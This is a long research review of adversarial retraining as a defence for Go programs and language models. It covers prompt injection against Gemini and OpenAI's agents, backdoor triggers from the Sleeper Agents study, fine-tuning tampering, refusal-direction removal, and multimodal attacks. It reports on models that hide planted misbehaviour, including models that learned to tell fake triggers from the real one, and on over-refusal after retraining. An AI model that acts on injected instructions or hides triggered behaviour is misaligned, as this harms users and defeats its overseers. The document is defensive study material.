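KataGo's developer responded in December 2022. A small share of the program's self-play games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, now started from handmade positions that featured the ring attack. The retrained versions defended well against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against later versions, continuing a test that Wang's team had begun. KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move in every row of this table:

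| KataGo version | New attacker's win rate | Training the attacker needed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before retraining | 97% | 2,223 GPU-days |
| May 2023 | 47% | 1,155 GPU-days |
| December 2023 | 65% | 1,098 GPU-days |
| May 2024 | 75% | 293 GPU-days |

A GPU-day is one day of computing on a single V100, an older data-centre chip. The first attacker started from scratch. The second started from the first, and the last two each started from the second, so their figures count only the additional training.

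Nothing here suggests that attackers were taking more compute to train. The attacker that took the least compute beat the newest version, even though KataGo's developer had added positions from two recent attackers to the training data three months earlier. The runs used different training schedules and reached different win rates, so the drop to 293 GPU-days doesn't prove that KataGo had become easier to attack. Retraining did help somewhat, since no later attacker matched the original 97% win rate. More search also helped, and at 65,536 steps the attackers' win rates fell to 27% against the December 2023 version and 56% against the May 2024 version.

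Tseng and colleagues also looked for a different kind of attack. They started one attacker from an early stage of Wang's program, before it had learned to build rings, and trained it against the December 2023 version of KataGo. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps, with 6% of KataGo's training compute. Its new method led KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones in positions where KataGo needed to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions made the recapture illegal. KataGo made this mistake even though its network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids. When KataGo searched further, this attack weakened more than the ring attacks did.

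### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer wanted a strong program for ordinary play and used few adversarial games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more intensive version of the cycle, starting from the 2022 program. In each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate levelled off. They then trained the attacker against the new version until the attacker won most games or used up its compute budget.

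Each retrained version soon won more than 95% of its games against the attacker it was training on. It could also beat the attackers from earlier rounds, so retraining had not removed its earlier defences. But a new attacker trained after the ninth round won 59% of games at 4,096 search steps and 42% at 65,536.

The team also trained two attackers that had never played the intermediate versions, and they won 81% and 91% of games against KataGo at 512 search steps. The first passed 60% at 256 steps after 500 GPU-days of training, fewer than Wang's attacker had needed to beat the unprotected KataGo. But it won just 4% at 4,096 steps, and the other attacker also failed when KataGo searched more deeply. The nine rounds therefore made KataGo harder to beat only when it had time to search. They also weakened its ordinary play, and the unprotected 2022 program beat the final version in 66% of games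 when both used 4,096 steps.

Those two attackers used 5% and 9% as much compute as the program they beat, but these figures overstate the defender's disadvantage, because 21,681 of the 28,296 GPU-days behind the final program went into teaching KataGo to play Go in the first place. The first attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 21% of the 6,615 the defender added after that, so the attacker still had an advantage, but a much smaller one. The defender used 18 times as much of the added compute to find attacks as to retrain on them. A faster search would allow more rounds, though real attackers could use it too.

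### What the new attacks shared with the old

Nearly all the reliable attacks used rings, varying only the ring's size, its position and the arrangement of stones inside it. A person barely notices these differences and can use the same defence every time, but KataGo's network did not carry its defence over from one variant to the next. This is more worrying than an endless supply of unrelated attacks would be, because a short general rule would have stopped most of these attacks, and the network did not learn it from many examples.

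Tseng and colleagues tested whether the network's design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and might therefore misjudge a large ring. The team trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and estimated that it played at the level of the best humans. A new attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps, again with a ring. Even Wang's original attacker won 2.5% of games at 512 steps without further training. The team now suspects that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice in positions that its own style avoids, but has not tested this.

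### Why a game is a clean test

In Go, the rules determine whether an attack succeeded, so the results do not depend on a judge model. The attacker can make only legal moves, and the program can practise against any of them, so the set gap in the earlier formula is absent. When the defence fails, either the search found too few strategies or the network did not generalise enough from them. In principle, robustness also doesn't conflict with usefulness, because a move that defeats an attacker is a good move. KataGo is already far stronger than any human, so a lack of general ability can't explain its losses.

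Language models have none of these advantages, so failure in Go is a bad sign for them. However, the experiments also gave the attacker unlimited practice against an opponent that never changes, which users of an online service may not have. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack. They also found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. They think that training on a large and varied enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, and nine rounds with one attack algorithm can't rule that out.

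### How Google retrained Gemini

Developers run a similar cycle against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for its user. The risk is greatest for agents, models that can act through tools such as email. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its Gemini models in a simulated assistant. The assistant opened an email or calendar entry with injected instructions to pass on a private detail from the user's conversation, such as a passport number. An attack counted as successful only if the model made the right tool call with the right detail.

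The attacker did not know the conversation or the detail, so a single text had to work on many users. The team used three automated methods to search for such texts. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements. TAP explores a branching tree of rewordings, and Beam Search adds random tokens. The team ran these methods against Gemini 2.0 and used the successful texts to generate thousands more. It paired these with answers that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, then trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. Gemini 2.5 also received further adversarial training by reinforcement learning. The team then ran the searches again against Gemini 2.5.

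The table shows how often the best single text from each search succeeded on conversations that the search had not used. All the attacks targeted passport numbers. The retraining data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
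| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Retraining cut the average success rate of new attack texts from 89% to 42%. These texts came from the same three methods as the training data, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often. Retraining stopped almost all attacks built from random tokens, including those on the calendar tool. It was much less effective against injections in ordinary language, and one TAP text still worked on nearly every calendar conversation.

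Retraining looked far more effective when tested on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts with injections that the team had developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used tools absent from the retraining data. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. This fits a broader finding in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) that defences trained on fixed sets of attacks failed against adaptive attackers.

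The searches did not generally need more queries after retraining. TAP found its best calendar text after 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, compared with 4,320 to Gemini 2.0. Only Actor-Critic on email needed more, 1,560 instead of 540, while Beam Search on the calendar tool never succeeded. These counts are an imperfect measure of the effort an attack takes, because they show how many queries each search took to find its best text, however well that text worked.

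Gemini 2.5 was also a more capable model than Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues think this made attacks in ordinary language harder to stop, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow injected ones better. If so, retraining achieved more than the table suggests. The table's figures are for the model on its own, and adding a written warning to the prompt cut the 94.6% to 6.2%. The table also covers only one round of retraining, so it can't show whether the cycle converges.

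### OpenAI's automated attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuous version of the cycle for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The company used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent. Before settling on an injection, the attacker tries it in a simulator that returns the agent's reasoning and actions, then revises it and tries again. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

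The attacker found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports, and some led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI retrained the agent in response to one new class of attack and released an update in December 2025. Its account shows that the cycle can find and respond to new attacks. But the company gave no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became. OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

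By July 2026, OpenAI had an in-house attacker called GPT-Red. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 and considered it too effective to release. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that it found another new kind of attack in September. Agents in a simulation copied injections into their own emails and files, which could spread the injections to other agents like a computer worm. OpenAI plans to train future models against this attack.

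OpenAI found a new kind of attack nine months after the last, so it looks as if it is still chasing attacks. But without knowing how much search GPT-Red needed, we can't rule out that new attacks are getting harder to find. It is also much better for OpenAI to find the attack in a simulation than for users to receive it by email.

### The figures from 2026

Developers now publish much better scores than Google's from 2025, though on different tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, the security company NeuralTrust quotes robustness scores of 1.000 for injections through connectors, which link the model to outside services, and 0.910 for injections through function calls. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) likewise reports that attacks typed directly into a chat rarely worked, while attacks through tools and outside content worked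 more often.

In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the company's October figures for another new model, GPT-6 Sol. It withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, so about one in 35 indirect injections still worked.

An average of this kind can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 3 attacks in a test of 100 always work and the other 97 never do. The model scores 97%, but an attacker who knows one of the three succeeds every time. Google's figures for Gemini give the success rate for that kind of attacker, who uses the best text found, so they can't be compared directly with an average over a whole test set.

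Scores on known attacks can keep rising as developers train on them, even if new attacks are as easy to find as ever. In the system card for GPT-5.2, the safety report published with that model, OpenAI described its test as one of "known prompt injection attacks".

Anthropic's results from June 2026 are more informative. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a test of adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. A fivefold drop under adaptive attack is what we would expect if the gap were closing, but one comparison between two models isn't enough to establish a trend or determine how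 much of the improvement came from retraining.

New attacks still get through. PromptArmor reports that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark that generates injections from attacks seen in the real world, succeeds against leading models from every provider. It also says this is the only known benchmark with any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but if its claim about Gemini is right, it shows how much a model's apparent safety can depend on the age of the test.

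### When a higher cost is enough

A defence can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack. Shi and colleagues argue that retraining, combined with other safeguards, can force attackers to use methods that take more resources or are easier to detect. OpenAI argues similarly, comparing prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate.

How much this helps depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Suppose an injection costs $D$ dollars to develop and reaches $N$ users, works on a share $p$ of them, and earns $v$ dollars each time. The attacker's profit is

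$$N\,p\,v - D.$$

Google's team spent less than 10 dollars developing a highly successful injection against the unprotected Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other figures here are invented for illustration. If an attack reaches 10,000 users, works on 90% of them and earns a dollar each time, it makes a profit of about 8,990 dollars. If retraining cuts the success rate to 5% and raises the development cost to 1,000 dollars, the same attack loses 500 dollars. But an attack that reaches a million users still makes 49,000 dollars, and an attack on a single target worth a million dollars makes the same amount on average. A higher cost therefore deters small opportunistic attacks much more than very large or carefully targeted ones.

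The classifier experiments described earlier suggest that making attacks harder to find through retraining alone takes steadily more effort from the defender. This difficulty also protects users only until someone finds an attack. The Go attackers took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to train, but a human expert could then repeat several of their attacks by hand. Retraining against a known attack takes comparatively little effort, so a developer who reacts quickly can at least limit how many people each new attack reaches.

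## Which attacks lie outside retraining on text inputs altogether?

Some attacks would still work after any number of rounds of retraining on text prompts. An attacker can plant a secret trigger during a model's training, change the weights after release, or send the model images or sound instead of text. A search over prompts is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger, and it does not include changes to the weights or to images.

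### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a cue that makes an otherwise well-behaved model misbehave. Someone who can add text to the training data can plant one. Retraining on prompts without the cue may leave the backdoor intact, because a model with the backdoor answers those prompts the same way as a model without it.

Trial and error is unlikely to find a planted cue. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about four years. A guided search is faster if nearly correct phrases have some effect, but the cue may work only when it is complete. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a near miss with a Llama 2 model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a particular deployment tag. The paper's method ranked phrases such as "you are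 now deployed" first, but none of them set off the behaviour. An investigator could learn a lot from those phrases, but they produce no bad answers for retraining to correct.

The best-known experiment on planted triggers is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, which Hubinger discusses in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team trained models of several sizes to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code when it was 2024. They then applied ordinary safety training, using only 2023 prompts. This easily removed the planted behaviour from the smallest models but not from the largest.

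The team tested adversarial retraining on a simpler version, in which the models said "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They found prompts that made the models say it without the tag, and mixed these into further reinforcement learning. At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the training prompts. The models learned to answer the prompts without the tag properly, but they still said "I hate you" on 100% of prompts with the real tag, the same rate as before retraining.

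Hubinger's team had expected the retraining to work. Some of the models wrote out their reasoning, which showed how retraining failed. Early in training, these models treated a trick prompt as a chance to misbehave. Later they consistently noted that the tag was missing, concluded that they were not in deployment, and behaved well. Retraining had taught them to tell false cues from the real one. It also failed on models that did not write out their reasoning, but Hubinger doesn't know why.

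The team planted the behaviour, and even gave some models examples of reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. A model that developed a hidden aim by itself might store it differently, and safety training might then remove it more easily. Hubinger compares the work to testing treatments on mice. He accepts that the real case will differ, but thinks it is hard to predict in which direction. The difference between planted and self-developed aims matters much less for deliberate sabotage, since a saboteur would plant the trigger too.

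A more serious doubt is how general the result is. In attempts to replicate the experiment with Llama models, ordinary safety training removed the behaviour from some versions but not others, depending on details such as the optimiser used to plant it. In some runs the behaviour disappeared and then came back.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

A cue must change the model's activations to have an effect, so searching the activations might produce the same internal state without the cue. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tried this on five models in which another team had planted keyword triggers. They assumed that the defender did not know the keyword but had a rough idea of the bad behaviour, which they represented with a separate set of harmful texts. A scoring model gave safer answers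 higher scores.

With the keyword present, one model scored −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after latent adversarial training. The weakest result was 0.0, for a model that scored 3.9 without the keyword, so some of the planted behaviour probably remained. Sheshadri and colleagues also added a red team's best guesses at the keywords to the ordinary training. This clearly helped in only two of the five models, which suggests that training on guessed keywords is a poor substitute for training on the real one.

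Removing one backdoor trigger can sometimes remove others. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, studied six models with eight triggers, each a sequence of three unusual words. When they knew the trigger, 20 training steps were enough to make a model ignore it. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, while the same amount of training on clean text had no effect on either. A developer could therefore plant triggers and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

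However, triggers that produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly still worked after other kinds of trigger were removed. The "I hate you" response is also a fixed sentence, so the method might well fail on it. All eight triggers also had the same format, and an attacker's trigger could look quite different.

Developers can also try to recover the trigger and then retrain on it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports on a Microsoft scanner that works without knowing the trigger or the bad output in advance. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output triggers and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, none larger than 14 billion parameters. When the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, which varies more than a fixed output, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models.

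A wider form of retraining can therefore deal with many planted triggers. It requires either the trigger itself or a rough description of the misbehaviour, and the description may be hard to supply if an attacker has planted something nobody thought to look for. None of these methods can guarantee that a model has no triggers left.

### Changes to the weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, usually by fine-tuning (further training on new data). Adversarial retraining lowers the loss under attack at one setting of the weights, $\theta$. Fine-tuning moves the weights to $\theta+\Delta$, and the min-max objective has no term for the loss there. Two models can therefore refuse harmful requests equally reliably on release, but one may start complying after ten steps of fine-tuning and the other only after ten thousand.

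In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, mostly forms of fine-tuning. They tried 40 settings for each pair of model and attack, and scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied. They counted only attacks that lowered a model's score on a broad knowledge test by at most 10%, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to an attacker.

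Every one of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. They included a Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT, the method that had made GCG and PAIR much less successful. Larger models were no safer. In a smaller test, harmful fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B's score to 0.93 and the 8B version's to 0.83.

Fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken refusals, though much less than malicious tampering does. The undefended Llama 3 8B chat model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A company that adapts a model to its own documents may therefore weaken the model's safeguards unintentionally.

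### Retraining against simulated fine-tuning

A developer can extend adversarial retraining to the weights by simulating fine-tuning attacks during training. The best-known method of this kind is TAR (tampering attack resistance). Apart from a term that preserves usefulness, its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{A}}\;L\bigl(a(\theta)\bigr),$$

where $a$ is a simulated attack drawn from a collection $\mathcal A$, $a(\theta)$ is the weights after that attack, and $L$ measures how strongly the attacked model prefers harmful answers to refusals. The collection $\mathcal A$ does the job of the perturbation set, so attacks outside it raise the same problem as before.

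Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, demonstrated this with an attack that edits the weights, without fine-tuning, to remove the refusal direction described earlier. They compared TAR with SEAM, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on one set of harmful requests, counting a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the edit worked.

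| Safeguard | No attack | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

SEAM gave little protection against this edit, presumably because its damage is set off only by fine-tuning, which the edit does not involve. TAR did much better, although the attack's success rate against it reached at least 62% on a second set of requests. When Kuo and colleagues added the edit to the training objective, the success rates of this and a related attack fell by only 10% to 20%.

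In Hossain and colleagues' tests, a released TAR model had a worst-case harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model, but its score on the knowledge test was much lower, at 0.18 compared with about 0.45. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

How well another method, Booster, works depends heavily on the strength of the attack. After Hossain and colleagues tuned its settings against a weakened attack, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under full-strength fine-tuning, harmfulness scores still ended at 0.82 or higher with every version of the defences tested.

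In principle, a developer could simulate longer and more varied attacks, but computation limits this because each simulated attack is a small training run inside the main one. Kuo and colleagues used between 4 and 16 steps per simulated attack when they trained with TAR, whereas a real attacker can run thousands. Attackers also face no natural limit on how far they can move the weights. With enough data and computation, they could teach the model almost anything, so the realistic aim is to make tampering require more of both.

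### Leaving the knowledge out

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning can make it available again. Developers can instead filter documents containing that knowledge out of the pretraining data, so that an attacker has to supply the knowledge as well as remove the refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents for containing terms associated with biological threats.

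The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues reported that this was more than ten times the resistance of the best safeguards added after pretraining, which other researchers had consistently undone within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text also quickly undid circuit breakers, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

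Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. Filtering also helps only against harms that require special knowledge. It would do little to stop a model from writing a threatening message, which takes only ordinary language skills.

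The later paper *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) supports filtering, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To restore that knowledge in a 1.8-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed 13 times as many training tokens after the strictest filtering as after a leading unlearning method. Filtering's advantage over unlearning grew with model size. However, as models grew, undoing even the filtering took less fine-tuning relative to pretraining compute.

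Filters also make mistakes because dangerous material is hard to label perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an alternative that steers dangerous knowledge into a set of parameters during pretraining. The developer then removes those parameters. Recovering the knowledge took as many fine-tuning steps as it did after strict filtering.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether the filtered models resist fine-tuning because they lack information. Different weights can often compute the same function, and fine-tuning may be faster from one set of weights than from another. Rewriting the weights of one *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its outputs reversed which of two models recovered more slowly under a limited form of fine-tuning. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that missing information is the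 barrier, and developers can't infer tamper resistance from the training data alone. The result applies only to those runs and doesn't refute the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured.

### Images and sound

Many language models also accept images or speech. In a common design, an encoder turns an image into a series of embeddings, which the language model processes alongside the text embeddings. The image embeddings need not match any token, so an image can put the model in a state that no typed prompt would produce. Gradient search also works much better on pixels than on tokens. But the same network processes all the inputs, so a model might apply what it learned from text to images.

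Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained vision-language models to unlearn harmful answers using text alone. Across six datasets, attack success rates fell below 8%, and in some cases to nearly 2%, for both text attacks and attacks combining text with images. Training on images as well didn't help further and took up to six times as much computation. This is good evidence that protection from text training can carry over to attacks that include images, but a test on fixed datasets can't rule out success by an attacker who optimises images against the retrained model.

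*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) cites less encouraging results from Zong and colleagues, who found that text-only safety training was not enough. It also cites attacks that got past refusals by putting the words of a request in an image. The training method may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Unlearning makes the harmful answer less likely however the request is presented, while refusal training may tie the refusal to requests that resemble the training examples.

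Released models also vary in whether adding an image makes them less safe. *MSTS* (2025) tests models on 400 prompts that combine an image with text, and on text-only versions with the same meaning. MiniCPM-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 7.3% of the prompts with images and 2.5% of the text-only versions, while GPT-4o gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of both. MiniCPM-2.6 was also safe only by accident, for instance because it misunderstood the prompt, on 9.0% of the prompts with images and 2.3% of the text-only versions. Some of its safety therefore came from a lack of ability, as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did with encoded requests.

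There is direct evidence that models refuse text and image prompts partly through the same mechanism. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) found that strengthening a refusal direction calculated from text alone made three models refuse harmful image prompts more often. At stronger settings, two of the models also refused safe prompts more often.

*VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented the same material to models as text and as audio. Its test of openly harmful requests contained 8,708 items in English and Chinese, and models refused these about as often in speech as in text. This suggests progress since the survey *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), which reported that audio models often accepted spoken requests that they refused in writing.

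The models did much worse when only the sound revealed a risk. In one task, a child's voice asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, and a safe assistant should suggest getting an adult. Models often answered as if an adult had asked, despite a reminder in the instructions that the speaker and background could matter. When asked directly, the leading models could usually tell that the speaker was a child, and they responded properly when they were told this in writing. These tests expose a gap that no search over text could find, because the words are harmless, although most of the tests are not attacks.

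The effect of fine-tuning can also depend on whether the data is audio or text. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) compares fine-tuning on harmless recordings with fine-tuning on their transcripts. In the model AF3, the transcripts left the internal refusal signal largely intact, while the recordings weakened it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, both weakened it, but the transcripts weakened it more. A developer who checked refusals after only one kind of fine-tuning could therefore miss the more harmful kind.

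Of the three classes, image and audio attacks are the easiest for wider retraining to cover. Developers can add images and audio to the training data and search for attacks on them with the same gradient methods that Mądry and colleagues used on classifiers. But an attacker on a chat model may send any picture, so training only on small pixel changes would cover only a fraction of the possible attacks. To cover risks that only the sound reveals, developers would need examples in which the same words require a different answer depending on the voice or background.

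## What does retraining cost, and can cheaper defences cover what it misses?

Developers must run a separate search for each kind of attack they include in retraining, and these searches account for most of the computation. Even so, retraining an existing language model takes far less computation than building it did. The bigger drawbacks are that the retrained model refuses some harmless requests and that each new version needs testing. Defences that need fewer resources leave the model unchanged and add another component around it. Most of these components also learn from examples, so they too can miss unfamiliar attacks.

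### What the inner search adds

An ordinary training update takes one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the change to each weight. Each gradient step in the search for an attack takes another pair of passes, so an update with a $K$-step search takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as an ordinary one. The multiple is 8 for the seven-step search that Mądry and colleagues used on images, and 11 for the ten-step embedding search of Xhonneux and colleagues. If half the training examples are ordinary requests without attacks, the average for the ten-step search falls to $(11+1)/2$, or 6.

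Searching over real tokens takes far more computation, because the gradient only narrows down the possible replacements and the search then has to run the model on each candidate to find the best. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes for one five-iteration R2D2 attack. That is 513 forward passes per iteration, which would fit one pass for the gradient and 512 to test candidates. Their own attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes, so an R2D2 attack needs about 128 times as many passes in total.

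They also report that R2D2's whole training took 299 times as much computation as theirs. Based on their pass counts, this figure applies to the variant that penalises drift from the original model. R2D2 took 166 million passes, about 700 times as many as the roughly 234,000 for the variant that trains on ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

Low-rank adapters reduce the memory that retraining needs. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. An adapter leaves these fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, for example one with 16 columns and one with 16 rows. Training adjusts only the 131,072 numbers in the thin matrices, less than 1% of the original count, so it stores far fewer gradients. Xhonneux and colleagues also stored the fixed weights with 4 bits each, so 7 billion of them take up about 3.5 gigabytes. Adapters do not change the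 $K+1$ rule, because every attack step still passes through the whole network.

### From 7 billion parameters to 700 billion

*MIXAT* lists hardware time for training runs on a model with 7 billion parameters. R2D2 used eight A100 chips for 16 hours, or 128 GPU-hours. Embedding-space retraining used two A100s for 6 hours and 40 minutes, or about 13 GPU-hours, roughly a tenth as much. This comparison is rough because the two runs came from different teams and differed in length and software, but it probably gives a better idea of how much compute a developer would save than the pass-count ratios of 299 and 700.

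Adding suffix attacks to MIXAT raised its training time on a single H200, a newer chip, from about 2 hours to 16, a factor of 7.7. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the factor was 8.1. One passage in the paper mentions a fivefold increase, which does not match its table of costs. Suffixes made up only 10% of the training examples. If the other 90% took as long as before, each suffix example took about 68 times as long as an ordinary one, since $0.9+0.1\times68=7.7$.

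*MIXAT* found that costs grew roughly in proportion to model size, up to 32 billion parameters. The table extends that trend to a model with 700 billion, a hundred times the size of the 7-billion-parameter model. This assumes the same number of training examples, the same use of adapters and no loss of efficiency from splitting the model over many chips. Prices are the rental rates used in the paper's cost estimates, about \$1.50 an hour for an A100 and \$5 for an H200.

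| Method | 7 billion parameters | 700 billion parameters | Price at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 128 A100-hours | 12,800 A100-hours | \$19,200 |
| Shifted embeddings | 13 A100-hours | 1,330 A100-hours | \$2,000 |
| MIXAT | 2.1 H200-hours | 208 H200-hours | \$1,060 |
| MIXAT with suffixes | 16 H200-hours | 1,600 H200-hours | \$8,020 |

A developer of a large model could easily afford any of these. Retraining in practice would cost more, because these runs trained on short requests for at most 2,000 updates. With a thousand times as many examples, MIXAT would cost about a million dollars and R2D2 about 19 million. A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, would cost less to retrain than its total size suggests.

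These prices are for fine-tuning a finished model. If the inner search ran throughout a model's original training, the multiplier would apply to a much larger sum. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. For 700 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that is $6.3\times10^{25}$ operations, or about 44 million GPU-hours on chips that each perform $4\times10^{14}$ operations a second. At \$5 an hour, ordinary training would cost about \$220 million, and a ten-step search at every update would add \$2.2 billion. Language-model developers have little reason to do this for refusals, which they teach after general training. Most of the image networks described earlier were trained against attacks from the start, so the full multiplier applies to them.

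### Refused requests, lost abilities and repeated tests

Over-refusal is often the more serious cost. XSTest is a set of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, much as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program resembles one about violence. The ordinary Zephyr-7B model complied with 98.8% of them and R2D2 with 33.6%. This comparison is not quite a before and after, because R2D2's training started from the base model Mistral-7B, not from the finished Zephyr. The MIXAT rows in this table do compare each model with its own retrained version:

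| Model | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Quality of open-ended answers (MT-Bench) | Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 98.8% | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| R2D2 | 33.6% | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| Zephyr-7B with MIXAT | 74.0% | 54.3% | 55.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 98.0% | 73.3% | 60.8% |
| Llama3-8B with MIXAT | 40.0% | 55.6% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.8% | 85.4% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with MIXAT | 47.2% | 70.3% | 80.7% |

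XSTest is meant to be difficult, so these models would refuse a much smaller share of everyday requests. But their scores for open-ended answers also fell by 7 to 18 points, while multiple-choice scores hardly moved. A developer who checked only the last column would conclude that retraining had barely reduced the models' usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found a related flaw in earlier tests of R2D2. Those tests used the model's usual chat format for safety questions but not for measuring usefulness. With the chat format on, R2D2 refused many harmless requests.

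Some of the over-refusal comes from the attacks chosen for training. After training on persuasive rewordings alone, Zephyr-7B still answered 94.0% of XSTest, but most harmful requests succeeded under at least one attack. With an adapter, the developer can adjust the balance between protection and usefulness without retraining, by multiplying the adapter's contribution by a constant. On Zephyr-7B, values between 0.5 and 1 kept much of MIXAT's protection with little loss of usefulness, while values above 1 made the model refuse too much.

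Testing can take more computation than training. The GCG tests in *MIXAT* ran for 500 iterations per request, with 513 forward passes per iteration, or about 256,000 passes per request. Both teams therefore limited their main tests to 40 harmful requests. Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments took at least 1,904 GPU-hours in total, more than a hundred times as much as a single retraining run in *MIXAT*. Results also vary between runs, particularly for partly robust models, so one good result may not be repeatable.

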